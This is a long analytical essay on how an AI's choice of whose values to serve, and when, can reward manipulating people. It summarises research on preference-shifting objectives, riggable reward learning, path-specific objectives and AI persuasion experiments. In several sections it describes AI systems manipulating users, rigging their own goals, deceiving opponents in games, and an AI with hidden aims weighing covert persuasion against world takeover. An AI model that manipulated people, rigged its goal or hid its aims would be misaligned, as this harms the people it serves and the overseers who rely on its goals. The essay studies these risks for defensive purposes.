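| Initial reward | Σ r(θ_0, t) | −500 | 50 |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ over t and θ of p_t(θ) · r(θ, t) | −500 | 50 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θ_t, t), without changing how the person would develop | Forbidden | 50 |
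| Myopic reward | r(θ_t, t) for the current step only | −100 | 10 |
| Privileged reward, if θ* is natural Bob | Σ r(θ*, t) | −500 | 50 |
| ParetoUD | No single total, since every version must accept the policy | Forbidden | Allowed |

Final reward is attractive because people often judge things better in hindsight. But it also gives the AI the most freedom to influence people, because the scores of their earlier versions don't count. Even with a single step, the AI would show Bob a conspiracy theory, because he would then be a conspiracy theorist and give that step +100. If the AI did nothing, natural Bob would give the step only +10. Alice's assistant works in much the same way.

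Some current training methods resemble these objectives. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the chatbot learns to produce the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, because the rater judges an answer after reading all of it, and the answer may have flattered the rater or hidden something. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time are closer to real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. These comparisons depend on idealised assumptions, such as that the system can tell a rater's cognitive state.

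Under initial reward, an AI can have a reason to change a person even though it ignores how the changed person would score the result. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An AI that maximises the ambitious Derek's scores encourages him to become a poet. He then dislikes the life and scores it at −10 a step, but the AI keeps encouraging him.

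Another example uses Overcooked, a cooking game in which a player can deliver onions or plates and comes to prefer whichever job he does. His AI partner can therefore influence his preferences by blocking one of the jobs, without trying to persuade him of anything. Suppose he starts out caring only about plates. Under initial reward, the AI has a reason to block him from the onions, since he might come to like delivering them and then spend less time on plates. Under real-time reward, it has a reason to block him from the plates until he learns to like onions, because each dish needs three onions but only one plate.

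Natural shifts reward scores each step by the values the person would have had at that point if the AI had done nothing. This avoids some lock-in. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, his starting self scores only the first step, and the Bob he would have become without the AI scores the other four. The best plan is to show him one more conspiracy theory and then stop, for a total reward of 140. But many systems make a new plan at every step. Such an AI would start each plan from Bob as he currently is, and because he would still be a conspiracy theorist each time, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories.

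Natural shifts reward also fails in Derek's case. He would still have his ambition if the AI did nothing, so the AI would encourage him, as it does under initial reward. And natural shifts reward doesn't reward the AI for helping someone become wiser than they would have been without it, which may be the purpose of a tutor or a therapist.

Constrained real-time reward limits the AI to policies under which the person's cognitive states follow the same probabilities as they would if the AI did nothing. This protects Bob and Derek, but it also rules out good influence. Myopic reward stops the AI from planning ahead. It protects natural Bob because his first conspiracy theory scores −100, but a Bob who is already a conspiracy theorist gets another one at every step.

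Privileged reward uses the scores of one version of the person, which the designers consider correct. Carroll and colleagues put CEV here, with θ* as an idealised state of mind that nobody can reach. They do not object to this objective if the designers choose the right θ*. If the designers choose influenced Bob, the AI will influence him forever, and if they choose ambitious Derek, it will make him a miserable poet.

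ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, gives every reachable version of the person a veto. It first keeps only the policies that all versions consider at least as good as the AI doing nothing. It then removes any policy for which another remaining policy is better for some version and worse for none. This works well for someone stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both think being stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. In Bob's case, each step of conspiracy theories lowers natural Bob's total by 110, so he would veto even one.

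These vetoes are very broad, because the reachable versions of a person include ones that only a terrible policy would create. If months of manipulation could make Bob hate weather forecasts, that possible Bob can veto weather forecasts now, even though nobody intends to create him. An AI with more ways to damage a person's judgment is therefore allowed to do less for him.

Kanwal and Tran also criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing. They overstate this slightly when they say that inaction always satisfies it. The veto never removes inaction, but in the career example ParetoUD then rules it out because either career is better for everyone.

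Their own limit on influence loosens constrained real-time reward by allowing a fixed amount of change instead of none. This would make little difference in Bob's case, because he changes completely in a single step. The AI must leave him alone if the limit is smaller than that change, and can turn him into a conspiracy theorist otherwise.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing may be the only permitted policy. Their examples show that these failures can happen, but not how common they would be, and don't rule out a better ninth objective. The case against the cautious objectives is weaker than the case against the others. Carroll and colleagues judge that constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD never lead to clearly bad behavior in the paper's main examples. Under these two objectives the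 AI mostly does nothing, but Bob's AI has only two actions, and a real assistant could also book his train. How much it could do without changing him at all is an empirical question.

### How far ahead the AI looks

The AI gains from influencing Bob only when the horizon is at least three steps, so a horizon of one or two steps removes that incentive. Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter horizon can help in two ways. An AI that plans only a few steps ahead can't carry out influence that takes longer, and it has less time to make up for the low reward it gets from influence that people dislike at first. But a short horizon can also lead the AI to ignore harms that appear later. A recommender system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it gets clicks immediately, while one that looks further ahead may not, because clickbait later disillusions users.

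For real-time reward, they prove a more general result about a person with two possible cognitive states. The world has finitely many states and no randomness, and a particular action permanently moves the person from one cognitive state to the other. If the long-run average score per step is higher after that change than under any policy that avoids it, then every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough. The proof doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he can change back, but the reasoning is similar, since a one-time loss in score matters less as the number of later steps grows.

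Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence when every optimal policy changes how the person develops, compared with the AI doing nothing. This definition includes side effects, unlike some earlier definitions, which counted only cases where the AI gains from the change itself. The broader definition seems more useful for choosing an extrapolation base, because a changed Mara goes into the base whether or not an AI meant to change her.

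No single planning horizon removes every kind of influence. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, but a system that plans further ahead may also learn how to make people addicted. In one artificial example, influence is optimal when the system plans over any odd number of steps and suboptimal when the number is even.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender might choose one video at a time, predicting for each how long the user will watch during the whole session. Its developers repeatedly deploy it, collect new data and retrain it. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, this process gradually approaches the policy that a system planning over the whole session would choose. Designers could therefore build a system that seems short-sighted but acts as if it planned ahead.

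### Bob and Diana

Carroll and colleagues then give a second example, with the same rewards and the same changes in cognitive state as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she assigns each nudge a reward of −100 and each step of doing nothing +10. When energised, she assigns nudges +100 and doing nothing −100.

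Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but might want it to nudge Diana. Any objective that depends only on the mathematical structure has to treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong about one of them if the right answers differ. Under real-time reward, the AI should influence both people, and under ParetoUD it should leave both alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure may not be enough to identify the right objective, even if there is one. They don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since a tired person may have good reason to want peace.

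The model may leave out whatever makes the cases different. Bob comes to believe things that are false, while Diana only gets off the couch. Kanwal and Tran's model could record this difference, because it separates a person's beliefs from her preferences, and what an AI does from how its designers have it present things. Carroll and colleagues accept that a more complete description might help, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant to the moral judgment.

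Extrapolation would add some of what is missing, because correcting false beliefs would lead it to treat Bob and Diana differently. But Diana's case also has to be distinguished from that of Mara, whose companion times its reminders of old slights. Correcting false beliefs may not distinguish them, because neither woman has to believe anything false. Their later approval doesn't distinguish them either, because both approve of the result.

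The same problem arises with ordinary changes of mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks whether an AI should follow people's latest moral judgments, earlier ones or some combination when those judgments change over time. It answers that this depends on why the judgments changed. If the later ones reflect a better-formed view, an AI should follow them. In other cases, it may be better to use the judgments people made when they considered all the information in front of them. Two people could give the same series of answers even though their judgments changed for different reasons.

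### From Bob's five steps to a base date

The objectives correspond roughly to the possible starting points for extrapolation, though only by analogy. Carroll and colleagues classify CEV as a kind of privileged reward, but they don't discuss base dates.

| Starting point | Nearest objective | How an AI could gain by changing people |
|---|---|---|
| Just before powerful AI | Initial reward | Pushing them towards what they used to want, or keeping them from trying anything else |
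| At launch | Final reward | Changing them before launch so that they will approve of its plans |
| Renewed as people change | Real-time reward | Moving them into a state that gives high scores and keeping them there |
| As they would have been without AI | Natural shifts reward | Pushing them towards what their imagined counterparts want |
| Average over several years | A mixture of versions | Changing them during whichever of those years it is active |

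Choosing people at launch combines two of the problems in the Bob example. Suppose an AI will act for five steps after launch, and Bob's cognitive state at launch determines all the scores, without extrapolation. The AI can earn at most 50 if Bob is in his natural state at launch, but it can earn 500 if it can turn him into a conspiracy theorist just before. The base is then fixed, so the AI keeps influencing him even if he later recovers. Before launch, the AI therefore faces something like final reward, while after launch the same choice of date works like initial reward and can lock in whatever happened before.

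If the scores come from Bob as he was before powerful AI, five steps of conspiracy theories are worth −500, whatever anyone did to him before launch. The early date has the advantage that nobody can now change what Bob wanted then, so changing him can no longer change what the AI is supposed to do. But the AI may still gain by changing what Bob does, as the examples of Derek and the onions show. An AI that works for Mara as she was at thirty might keep her away from an experience that would make her live differently at forty-one.

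The incentive at launch also requires someone who can act beforehand and cares what happens afterwards. Mara's software company trained her companion to maximise minutes of use, so a superintelligence's later decisions don't affect its reward. Its influence on the base is a side effect, and choosing an early date would not remove its reason to keep her at home. The incentive is stronger for an AI, a company or a state with a stake in the result.

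With extrapolation, the AI would maximise the sum of r(E(θ_L), t) over the steps after launch, where θ_L is the person at launch and E(θ) is the version that extrapolation produces from θ. If extrapolation gave the same result for Bob with and without the conspiracy theories, an AI would gain nothing by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob is a favourable case for extrapolation because conspiracy theories are largely false beliefs.

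An AI trying to change the result of extrapolating Mara's values would gain nothing by giving her a false belief, but it could gain by fostering an attachment that extrapolation leaves in place.

Carroll and colleagues leave this step out because they consider only states of mind that a person could reach. They also assume that designers know every version's scores and how each action changes the person. They think this makes their conclusion stronger, since choosing an objective is still hard even with that knowledge. Real designers would have to estimate the scores and effects over years of use, and they would find it hard to define even "doing nothing" in a society full of other AI systems.

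The model has one person, whereas an extrapolation base has billions. Carroll and colleagues suggest that society's combined preferences could replace one person's. In the invented community of 100, the combined preferences would show the fall in support for V, but not how much of it came from people changing their minds.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a whole population rather than one user. It examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the pattern of connections between people, and the differences among them. A designer would need these features to represent a case like Mara's empty dinner table.

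The DR-MDP is also limited because each version of a person scores what the AI does, but not how the AI changes her. Bob may not mind conspiracy theories but still object to becoming a conspiracy theorist. He can express this only by giving the AI's action a low score. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score the change from one cognitive state to another. The model could then represent an objection to secretly timed reminders, but the designer would still have to choose between Mara's scores at thirty and her scores at forty.

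## Proposals for keeping the choice of base from rewarding manipulation

The Bob example involves one AI and one man, but in a real transition many others would want to influence what a superintelligence concludes people want. If the designers extrapolate from people as they are at launch, anyone who can change those people beforehand helps choose the base.

### Who gains before launch

In the invented community of 100, 70 adults hold V at the start, and the machine acts on a value only if at least 60 people hold it. If a company that sells AI companions persuades 11 of the 70 to give up V, support falls to 59, and the machine will not arrange the future around human friendship, even though most people still want it to. If the machine instead takes everyone as they were at the start, the same 11 conversions gain the company nothing.

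Governments, churches and political movements would have similar reasons to campaign. A victory at launch could last as long as the machine does, so it would be worth spending far more on than an election victory, which lasts only a few years. Some campaigners would sincerely believe they were helping everyone, and a charity that shows people films of slaughterhouses might be right. Even a movement that would rather leave people alone would find it hard not to campaign if its rivals were doing so.

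AI systems with aims of their own could also try to shift people's values. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* imagines an AI that wants there to be more red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could promote them by designing a flag, spreading a slang word or, if it talks to billions of people a day, implying that admired people like stripes. People usually expect such an AI to hide its aim until it can seize power. But if it has one chance in a thousand of taking over the world and an even chance of winning 1% of the future by persuasion, it can expect 0.1% of the future from attempting takeover and 0.5% from persuasion.

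The essay limits its claim to fairly superficial values, and extrapolation might well remove a taste for stripes. According to the essay, people might also lose nothing if an AI slipped its favourite pattern into symbols they enjoyed using anyway. One reader replied that the case would be different if the AI wanted people to spend all their time making stripes. The essay doesn't discuss extrapolation, but a base taken at launch would seem to make persuasion more attractive to such an AI, because a superintelligence might preserve any change in people's values that lasted until then.

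### Controlling the records of past people

Extrapolating from Mara's values at thirty removes the reward for persuading her later, because later persuasion can't change what she valued then. But a machine would have to reconstruct those values from whatever records survive, which creates a reward for controlling the records. This is an inference from how the procedure would have to work, not a report of documented cases.

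A company could distort the record of Mara's values without forging anything. Suppose it holds records of 100 of her free evenings at thirty, and she spent 90 of them with friends. If it deletes 60 of those 90, the remaining records show 30 evenings out of 40, or 75%. Every surviving record is accurate, but together they make Mara look less attached to her friends than she was. The people who build the model that fills in the gaps could also distort the result, since they can decide how far her silence about something counts as indifference to it.

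Several organisations with different interests could each keep a sealed copy of the records. They could also publish a short code computed from each file, which would no longer match if someone altered the file. These steps would protect the archive from later tampering, but they wouldn't show that it was complete to begin with. The organisations would also hold the private messages of millions of people for decades, and might find other uses for them.

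Protecting an archive still seems easier than protecting people from persuasion. A custodian can copy an archive once and lock it away, but people have to keep talking to one another and, increasingly, to AI systems.

### Learning what people want without steering the answer

The people guarding the archive must also consider how the AI that reads it learns its goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that has to learn its goal while already pursuing it. The paper compares this AI to a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the first answer as final. Being a banker earns a reward of 10, and being a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

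They call a learning process riggable if the AI's actions affect which goal it can expect, on average, to end up with. Let π be the AI's policy, h a complete history of its actions and observations, and e(h) the average reward function it would have after that history. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, Σ P(h | π) e(h) is the same for every π. In the child's case the sum is the banker's reward function if it asks its mother and the doctor's if it asks its father, so the process is riggable.

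A riggable process can make an AI do things that are bad by every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 9 points is more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested a version in which the child moves around a small grid, each step takes 0.1 off its score, and both parents would say "doctor". Until the child asks one of them, it counts each career as half right. It therefore avoids its parents and goes straight for the banker's money, scoring 4.9 by its own reckoning but −0.1 by the goal its parents would have given it. An AI that is supposed to find out what people want could similarly score higher by its own reckoning if it didn't ask.

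Making a process unriggable does not stop every kind of manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the AI makes the swap.

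The stronger condition is that the AI cannot influence the process at all. Its goal then depends only on facts about the world (μ), and its experience (h) is only evidence about which facts hold: P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where R is a reward function and the sum runs over the possible worlds. For instance, if the child's parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals what both think.

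Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to illustrate how to stop an AI from manipulating its own goal. If the AI must follow the instructions that someone will put in the envelope an hour from now, it can write them itself. It can't change its goal if it must instead follow what the envelope contained an hour ago, or what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the AI on. In the second case, the AI can still write a message, but it can't learn from that message what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

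These closely match three of the possible bases: people at launch, people before powerful AI, and people as they would have been without AI. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence with a past base would gain nothing from editing Mara's old messages if it reasoned correctly and knew what it had done. A company that edited them first could still fool it, so the archive needs protection mainly from outsiders.

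Unlike the past envelope, the counterfactual one requires a theory of how people would have changed. Both require designers to work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because an AI can influence those humans. A designer can't fully protect the base from rigging while leaving living people free to change it.

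### Ignoring effects that pass through preferences

An AI that knows exactly whose wishes it serves may still gain by changing those wishes. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove this gain with a causal diagram, which uses arrows to show what affects what. In the diagram for Mara's companion, its actions affect its reward by two routes. One runs through her preferences, and the other runs through the rest of her world, such as a dinner it books. The rest of her world also affects her preferences, so another arrow connects the two routes.

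The companion has an incentive to control her preferences only if its actions can affect its reward by changing them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore delete the arrows into her preferences from the causal diagram when they calculate the reward. They score an action by how well it would turn out if it changed the rest of the world as it really would, but her preferences developed as they would have under some default action. The companion still gets credit for booking a dinner she likes, but not for making her easier to please.

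Somebody has to supply the preferences she would have had, and they suggest three ways:

- Simulate how her preferences would develop under a policy that people trust.
- Use a rule for how such preferences usually change.
- Freeze them as they are now.

Freezing requires the least knowledge, but it works only if Mara's preferences would have changed little anyway. On the invented figures, it would hold her at 90 evenings with friends, although age and tiredness alone would have reduced that to 80 by the time she was forty. Simulation could account for that change if the model of her life were good enough.

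Experiments can't fully solve the problem. Over more than one step, the calculation depends on a situation nobody can observe, in which Mara lives in the world the companion changed but has the preferences she would have had without those changes. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this calculation requires further assumptions, which are easier to justify in a simulator than in real life.

They first tried the method on an AI that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a man is standing on the short route, and the AI can push him into the river. An ordinary AI pushes him, while one that ignores any effects its actions have by changing his position takes the long route. But if that AI acts at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushes him in by accident and then takes the short route. Similarly, when a base is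 being chosen, an AI with no reason to change Mara might still take advantage of a change that it or somebody else had already caused.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, later tested path-specific objectives in two tiny games about deception, not preference change. In one, a player who is usually strong but sometimes weak chooses whether to defend or retreat. The opponent sees only that choice and wants to attack a weak player. With no safeguard, the player's best policy is always to defend, which deceives the opponent whenever the player is weak. The player became honest when its objective excluded the effect of its choice on the opponent's decision. In the other game, the player could earn points only by influencing the opponent's guess, so it learned nothing when that effect was removed.

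The second result is a serious problem for an adviser because, as Sahbane and colleagues point out, an AI that cannot gain from influencing a person also has no reason to teach her or persuade her honestly. Their alternative checks each proposed policy for deception and keeps the last safe one if the new one fails. It found the best honest policy in both games. But it needs a safe policy to start from, and it tests every possible situation, which is practical only when there are very few situations. Its definition of deception also requires a false belief, so Mara's tuned companion could pass the check.

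### Influence that nobody intends

Removing the reward for changing people does not stop an AI from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues show this with simulated recommenders that earn a point for each click, in a model where users become more interested in the topics they see. Path-specific objectives, which remove the reward for changing users' preferences, slowed the drift in those preferences with little loss of accuracy. But preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommender chose topics at random. An accurate recommender causes more drift than a random one, even without a reward for doing so, because it shows people the same topics more often.

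Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method makes an AI safe only if what it might influence is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They suggest political preferences might be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. Mara's attachment to her friends seems less stable, because a companion can erode it just by being pleasant every evening.

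A designer could instead penalise the change itself, whatever caused it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by the researcher who led the work on Bob, proposes this. The method uses records of what people saw and chose to train a model that predicts how a new recommender would change their preferences. It then compares the prediction with two outcomes that the designers consider safe. One is no change at all, and the other is how people would change under a recommender that picked items at random, which stands in for having no recommender.

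At each step, the recommender's reward is the sum of three scores for the item the user chose: its value according to her current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed under random recommendations. Changing her preferences so that she loves the item raises only the first score.

They tested this on simulated users, because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences to check the answer. These are the average totals for recommenders that plan ahead:

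| Items judged by | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Users' current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Engagement, in the first row, falls by about 30%, which a company would notice, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. The gains in the other two rows are less impressive than they look, because the recommender was trained to raise those scores. A more encouraging result is that the method still worked when the recommender trained on a model learned from users' choices instead of on the true rules for how users change. Judged by the true rules, that recommender's three scores totaled 15.52 with penalties and 3.36 without.

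They also chose a setting that rewarded manipulation, and they expect real people to change in more complicated ways. Random recommendations are a poor guide to life without AI, and treating every other change as suspect would penalise the honest adviser as well as the tuned companion. The penalty also depends only on the items a user chooses. If Mara's feed contained nothing about choirs, she could stop caring about singing without affecting her score.

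All these designs work only if whoever trains the AI cooperates. A laboratory could apply them to its own superintelligence, and a regulator could require them of companies that make AI companions, but a government that hoped to shape the base would have no reason to apply them to its own propaganda.

### Fixing the date early

If the designers commit to a base date that has already passed, outsiders lose their reason to campaign. Announcing a date five years ahead would give them a reason to campaign for five years. Leaving the date open is not much better, because any day might later be chosen, so everyone has some reason to keep influencing people.

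An early commitment is also easier to negotiate, because rivals don't yet know which of them will be more powerful. They may not have time for a detailed agreement, but they could promise to honour the terms they would have agreed to before they knew who was ahead, according to a good prediction.

The commitment to a date also has to last until launch. If AI companies have changed most people's values by year ten, most people may want a later date, and the companies will have benefited from changing those values. A rule that nobody can amend would prevent this but would also preserve any mistake in it. A possible compromise is to let the people in the early base, once extrapolated, decide whether later changes should count. Companies would then gain nothing by persuading people after the early date, and a moral discovery made after it could still count. This compromise would depend entirely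 on reconstructing the earlier people well, which would make control of the records even more valuable.

The records are worth preserving even if nobody can agree on a date. Preserving them keeps the early date available without committing anyone to it, although it doesn't yet remove the reward for persuasion.

### Agreements not to manipulate

Anyone who prefers a base taken at launch has to restrain the campaigners directly. One approach is to separate the struggle for power from how people work out what they want. People would leave the struggle to AI systems that earned money and kept them safe, and would think, argue and change at their own pace. If the AI systems protected them well enough, their conclusions wouldn't depend much on who was winning. This is less demanding than a pause, which would require armies and companies to stop competing altogether.

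Persuasion is hard to separate in this way because it can both teach and manipulate. Mara learns from arguing with Tom, but Tom can also exploit her fears while they argue. They could think separately for years and compare their conclusions afterwards, but neither would learn from the other during that time, and each might return with a cleverer AI and worse intentions. They could also agree early on to rule out certain methods, and whole communities could adopt similar rules.

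Enforcement would be difficult. An attacker who generates thousands of messages and picks the one most likely to work needs a good model of Mara, and a defender needs one about as good to recognise the message as dangerous. If people can't tell honest argument from manipulation, small groups of friends may still reason well together but have no way to convince outsiders. Those who can afford the most advertising would also lose the most under the rules, so they would have a motive to use their advantage before any agreement took effect.

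A deeper objection to separation is that competition may help keep people's thinking sound. Groups with foolish beliefs tend to lose money, wars or members, and some good habits of reasoning spread partly because the societies that had them were successful. People whom AI systems shield from every consequence could come to believe almost anything and go on believing it. Defenders of separation can reply that poverty and defeat also push people towards beliefs that help them win, whether or not those beliefs are true. Neither side can cite a society that has tried separation.

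A ban on all manipulation would probably fail because people disagree about what counts as manipulation. A ban on secretly training AI companions to keep people away from their friends looks more practical, because inspectors could examine training records and test the product. It would also apply to a company that cared only about subscriptions and had never thought about value extrapolation.

### What each base rewards

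The table pairs the main choices with the remedies that suit them best. None of the technical papers discusses extrapolation bases, so matching their methods to a base is always an inference. Entries in italics are themselves inferences, and the rest apply points that the sources make about simpler cases.

| Base | Who gains from influence | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at launch | *Companies, governments and movements that can change minds before launch*; AI systems with unusual values | Agreements against manipulation; path-specific objectives for AI systems | Hard to enforce; the objectives also remove the reward for teaching |
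| People just before powerful AI | *Whoever controls the records and models, or can get the date moved* | *Early commitment to a past date, with sealed copies of the records* | *Less privacy, and later moral learning may not count* |
| People as they would have been without AI | *Whoever builds the simulation or chooses what it leaves out* | Counterfactual learning, as with the third envelope | Requires knowledge of a history that never happened |
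| An average over several years | *Persuaders, though each year of influence counts for less* | *Fixing the years in advance* | *Influence from the chosen years stays in* |
| A base renewed as people change | *Persuaders, for as long as the machine runs* | Penalties for induced shifts | Less engagement, and good changes count as suspect |

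## Controlled experiments on persuasion, advice and companionship

Penalties and agreements against manipulation are worth having only if AI systems can change what people want. The figures for Mara's evenings are invented, and no experiment has followed anyone through ten years with an AI companion. Researchers have randomly assigned people to talk to an AI or do something else, and compared the groups. Random assignment matters because people who choose AI companions may already differ from people who don't. These trials last from a few minutes to a few weeks, and most measure opinions, actions or feelings rather than values.

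### Changing people's minds about policy

The most demanding test of AI persuasion compared it with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much further each persuader moved participants' ratings than the control conversation did.

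| Persuader | Effect on agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The AI beat debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours at the researchers' expense and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them then practised against the AI for another eight hours, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

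The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, so its advantage seems to have come mainly from saying more.

Among participants who initially opposed the proposal they discussed, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders. In the invented community of 100, persuading about 16% of the people who held V to give it up was enough to keep the machine from acting on it. If values changed as easily as these opinions, conversations like these could persuade that many people in an afternoon.

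But most of the change in opinion did not last. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants, usually about ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 rated the proposals again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The remaining 0.4-point human effect could be chance, but the AI's remaining effect, though small, is probably real.

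In an earlier, larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. In the part of the study with a follow-up, only 36% to 42% of the immediate persuasive effect remained after one month.

Because these effects fade, timing matters to anyone who wants to influence a base taken at launch. On the 2026 figures, a conversation the day before launch would shift the base about seven times as much as the same conversation ten months earlier. Averaging people's views over several years would remove most of that advantage, so an average base looks more useful against this kind of influence than it did against Mara's slow drift.

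The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After a conversation, 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, they increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, participants were offered the same choice with another £1. By then, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had any detectable effect.

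Changes to factual beliefs may last longer. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two papers on belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand used conversations with an AI to weaken people's belief in these theories and followed the participants for two months. A later paper by Costello and colleagues found that AI can also persuade people to adopt such theories. Neither result should trouble a designer much, because extrapolation can correct false beliefs.

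### Why a changed opinion is not a changed value

A person's opinion of a policy depends partly on what she cares about and partly on what she thinks the policy will do, so a change in her rating doesn't show which of these changed. Suppose a woman supports a rent cap because she wants poor tenants to be able to stay in their homes. An AI tells her that landlords will respond by selling, and her support falls from 70 points to 50, though she wants the same thing for tenants as before. Her support might have fallen by the same 20 points if the AI had instead persuaded her that tenants matter less than she thought.

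The donations involved real money, but they don't show whether participants' values changed either. The researchers instructed the AI to explain what a gift achieves, and someone who learns that a small sum does more good than she thought may give more without caring more about children. She might also give more because she has just had a pleasant conversation about giving.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both groups the same full set of facts and the best arguments on each side, then asking again. If the gap between the groups closed, the AI had probably changed what people believed, whereas a remaining gap might mean it had changed what they cared about. This test would be a small, crude version of extrapolation. Neither persuasion study tried it, so the 13.9 points measure only how far AI can move an opinion before people hear counterarguments. The fading slightly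 suggests that values moved little, since someone who had come to care less about tenants would presumably still do so ten months later.

The two studies also offer some evidence about whether better information would undo the change. In the 2025 study, the most persuasive instruction to the AI was to provide facts and evidence. It raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, but it also made several models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average AI made fewer than six, 16% of them inaccurate.

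When the researchers told one model to make things up, it said more false things but was no more persuasive, so inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making many claims. In the 2026 experiments, too, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. This suggests that an extrapolation procedure could not undo the persuasion just by correcting the false claims.

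If the most persuasive AI makes 22 claims and a machine later corrects the false ones, a person still has about 15 true claims, nearly all supporting one side. Extrapolation would also have to supply the case for the other side, as it would after any one-sided advice. These studies contain no evidence that it would fail to do so.

 

In the 2025 study, giving the AI information about the person it was talking to, so that it could tailor its arguments, added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average. That is a smaller effect than many people fear.

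### Following advice

People may follow an AI's suggestions about their own lives even if they resist an argument about rents. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the AI's advice.

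In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so the difference of 16 points is a better measure than that figure of what a conversation about personal problems adds. Still, 62% of people with the most serious problems reported doing what the AI suggested. Giving the AI personal details raised the rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The advice temporarily lowered people's well-being, and at the follow-up they were no better or worse off than those who had talked about hobbies.

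People reported changes in their behaviour, which can change without their values changing. For example, a man who rewrites his job application on an AI's advice still wants the same job. The new job may change what he cares about over the next five years, but a follow-up after three weeks is too early to detect this.

Repeated advice might affect people differently from a single conversation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another knew the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third knew nothing about them. Repeated use had more effect than the version on how competent, useful and close the AI seemed. Asking an AI for advice could also affect how willing people said they were to ask other people. But all three groups used an AI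 every day, so their changes over the five days can't be compared with those of people who didn't use one.

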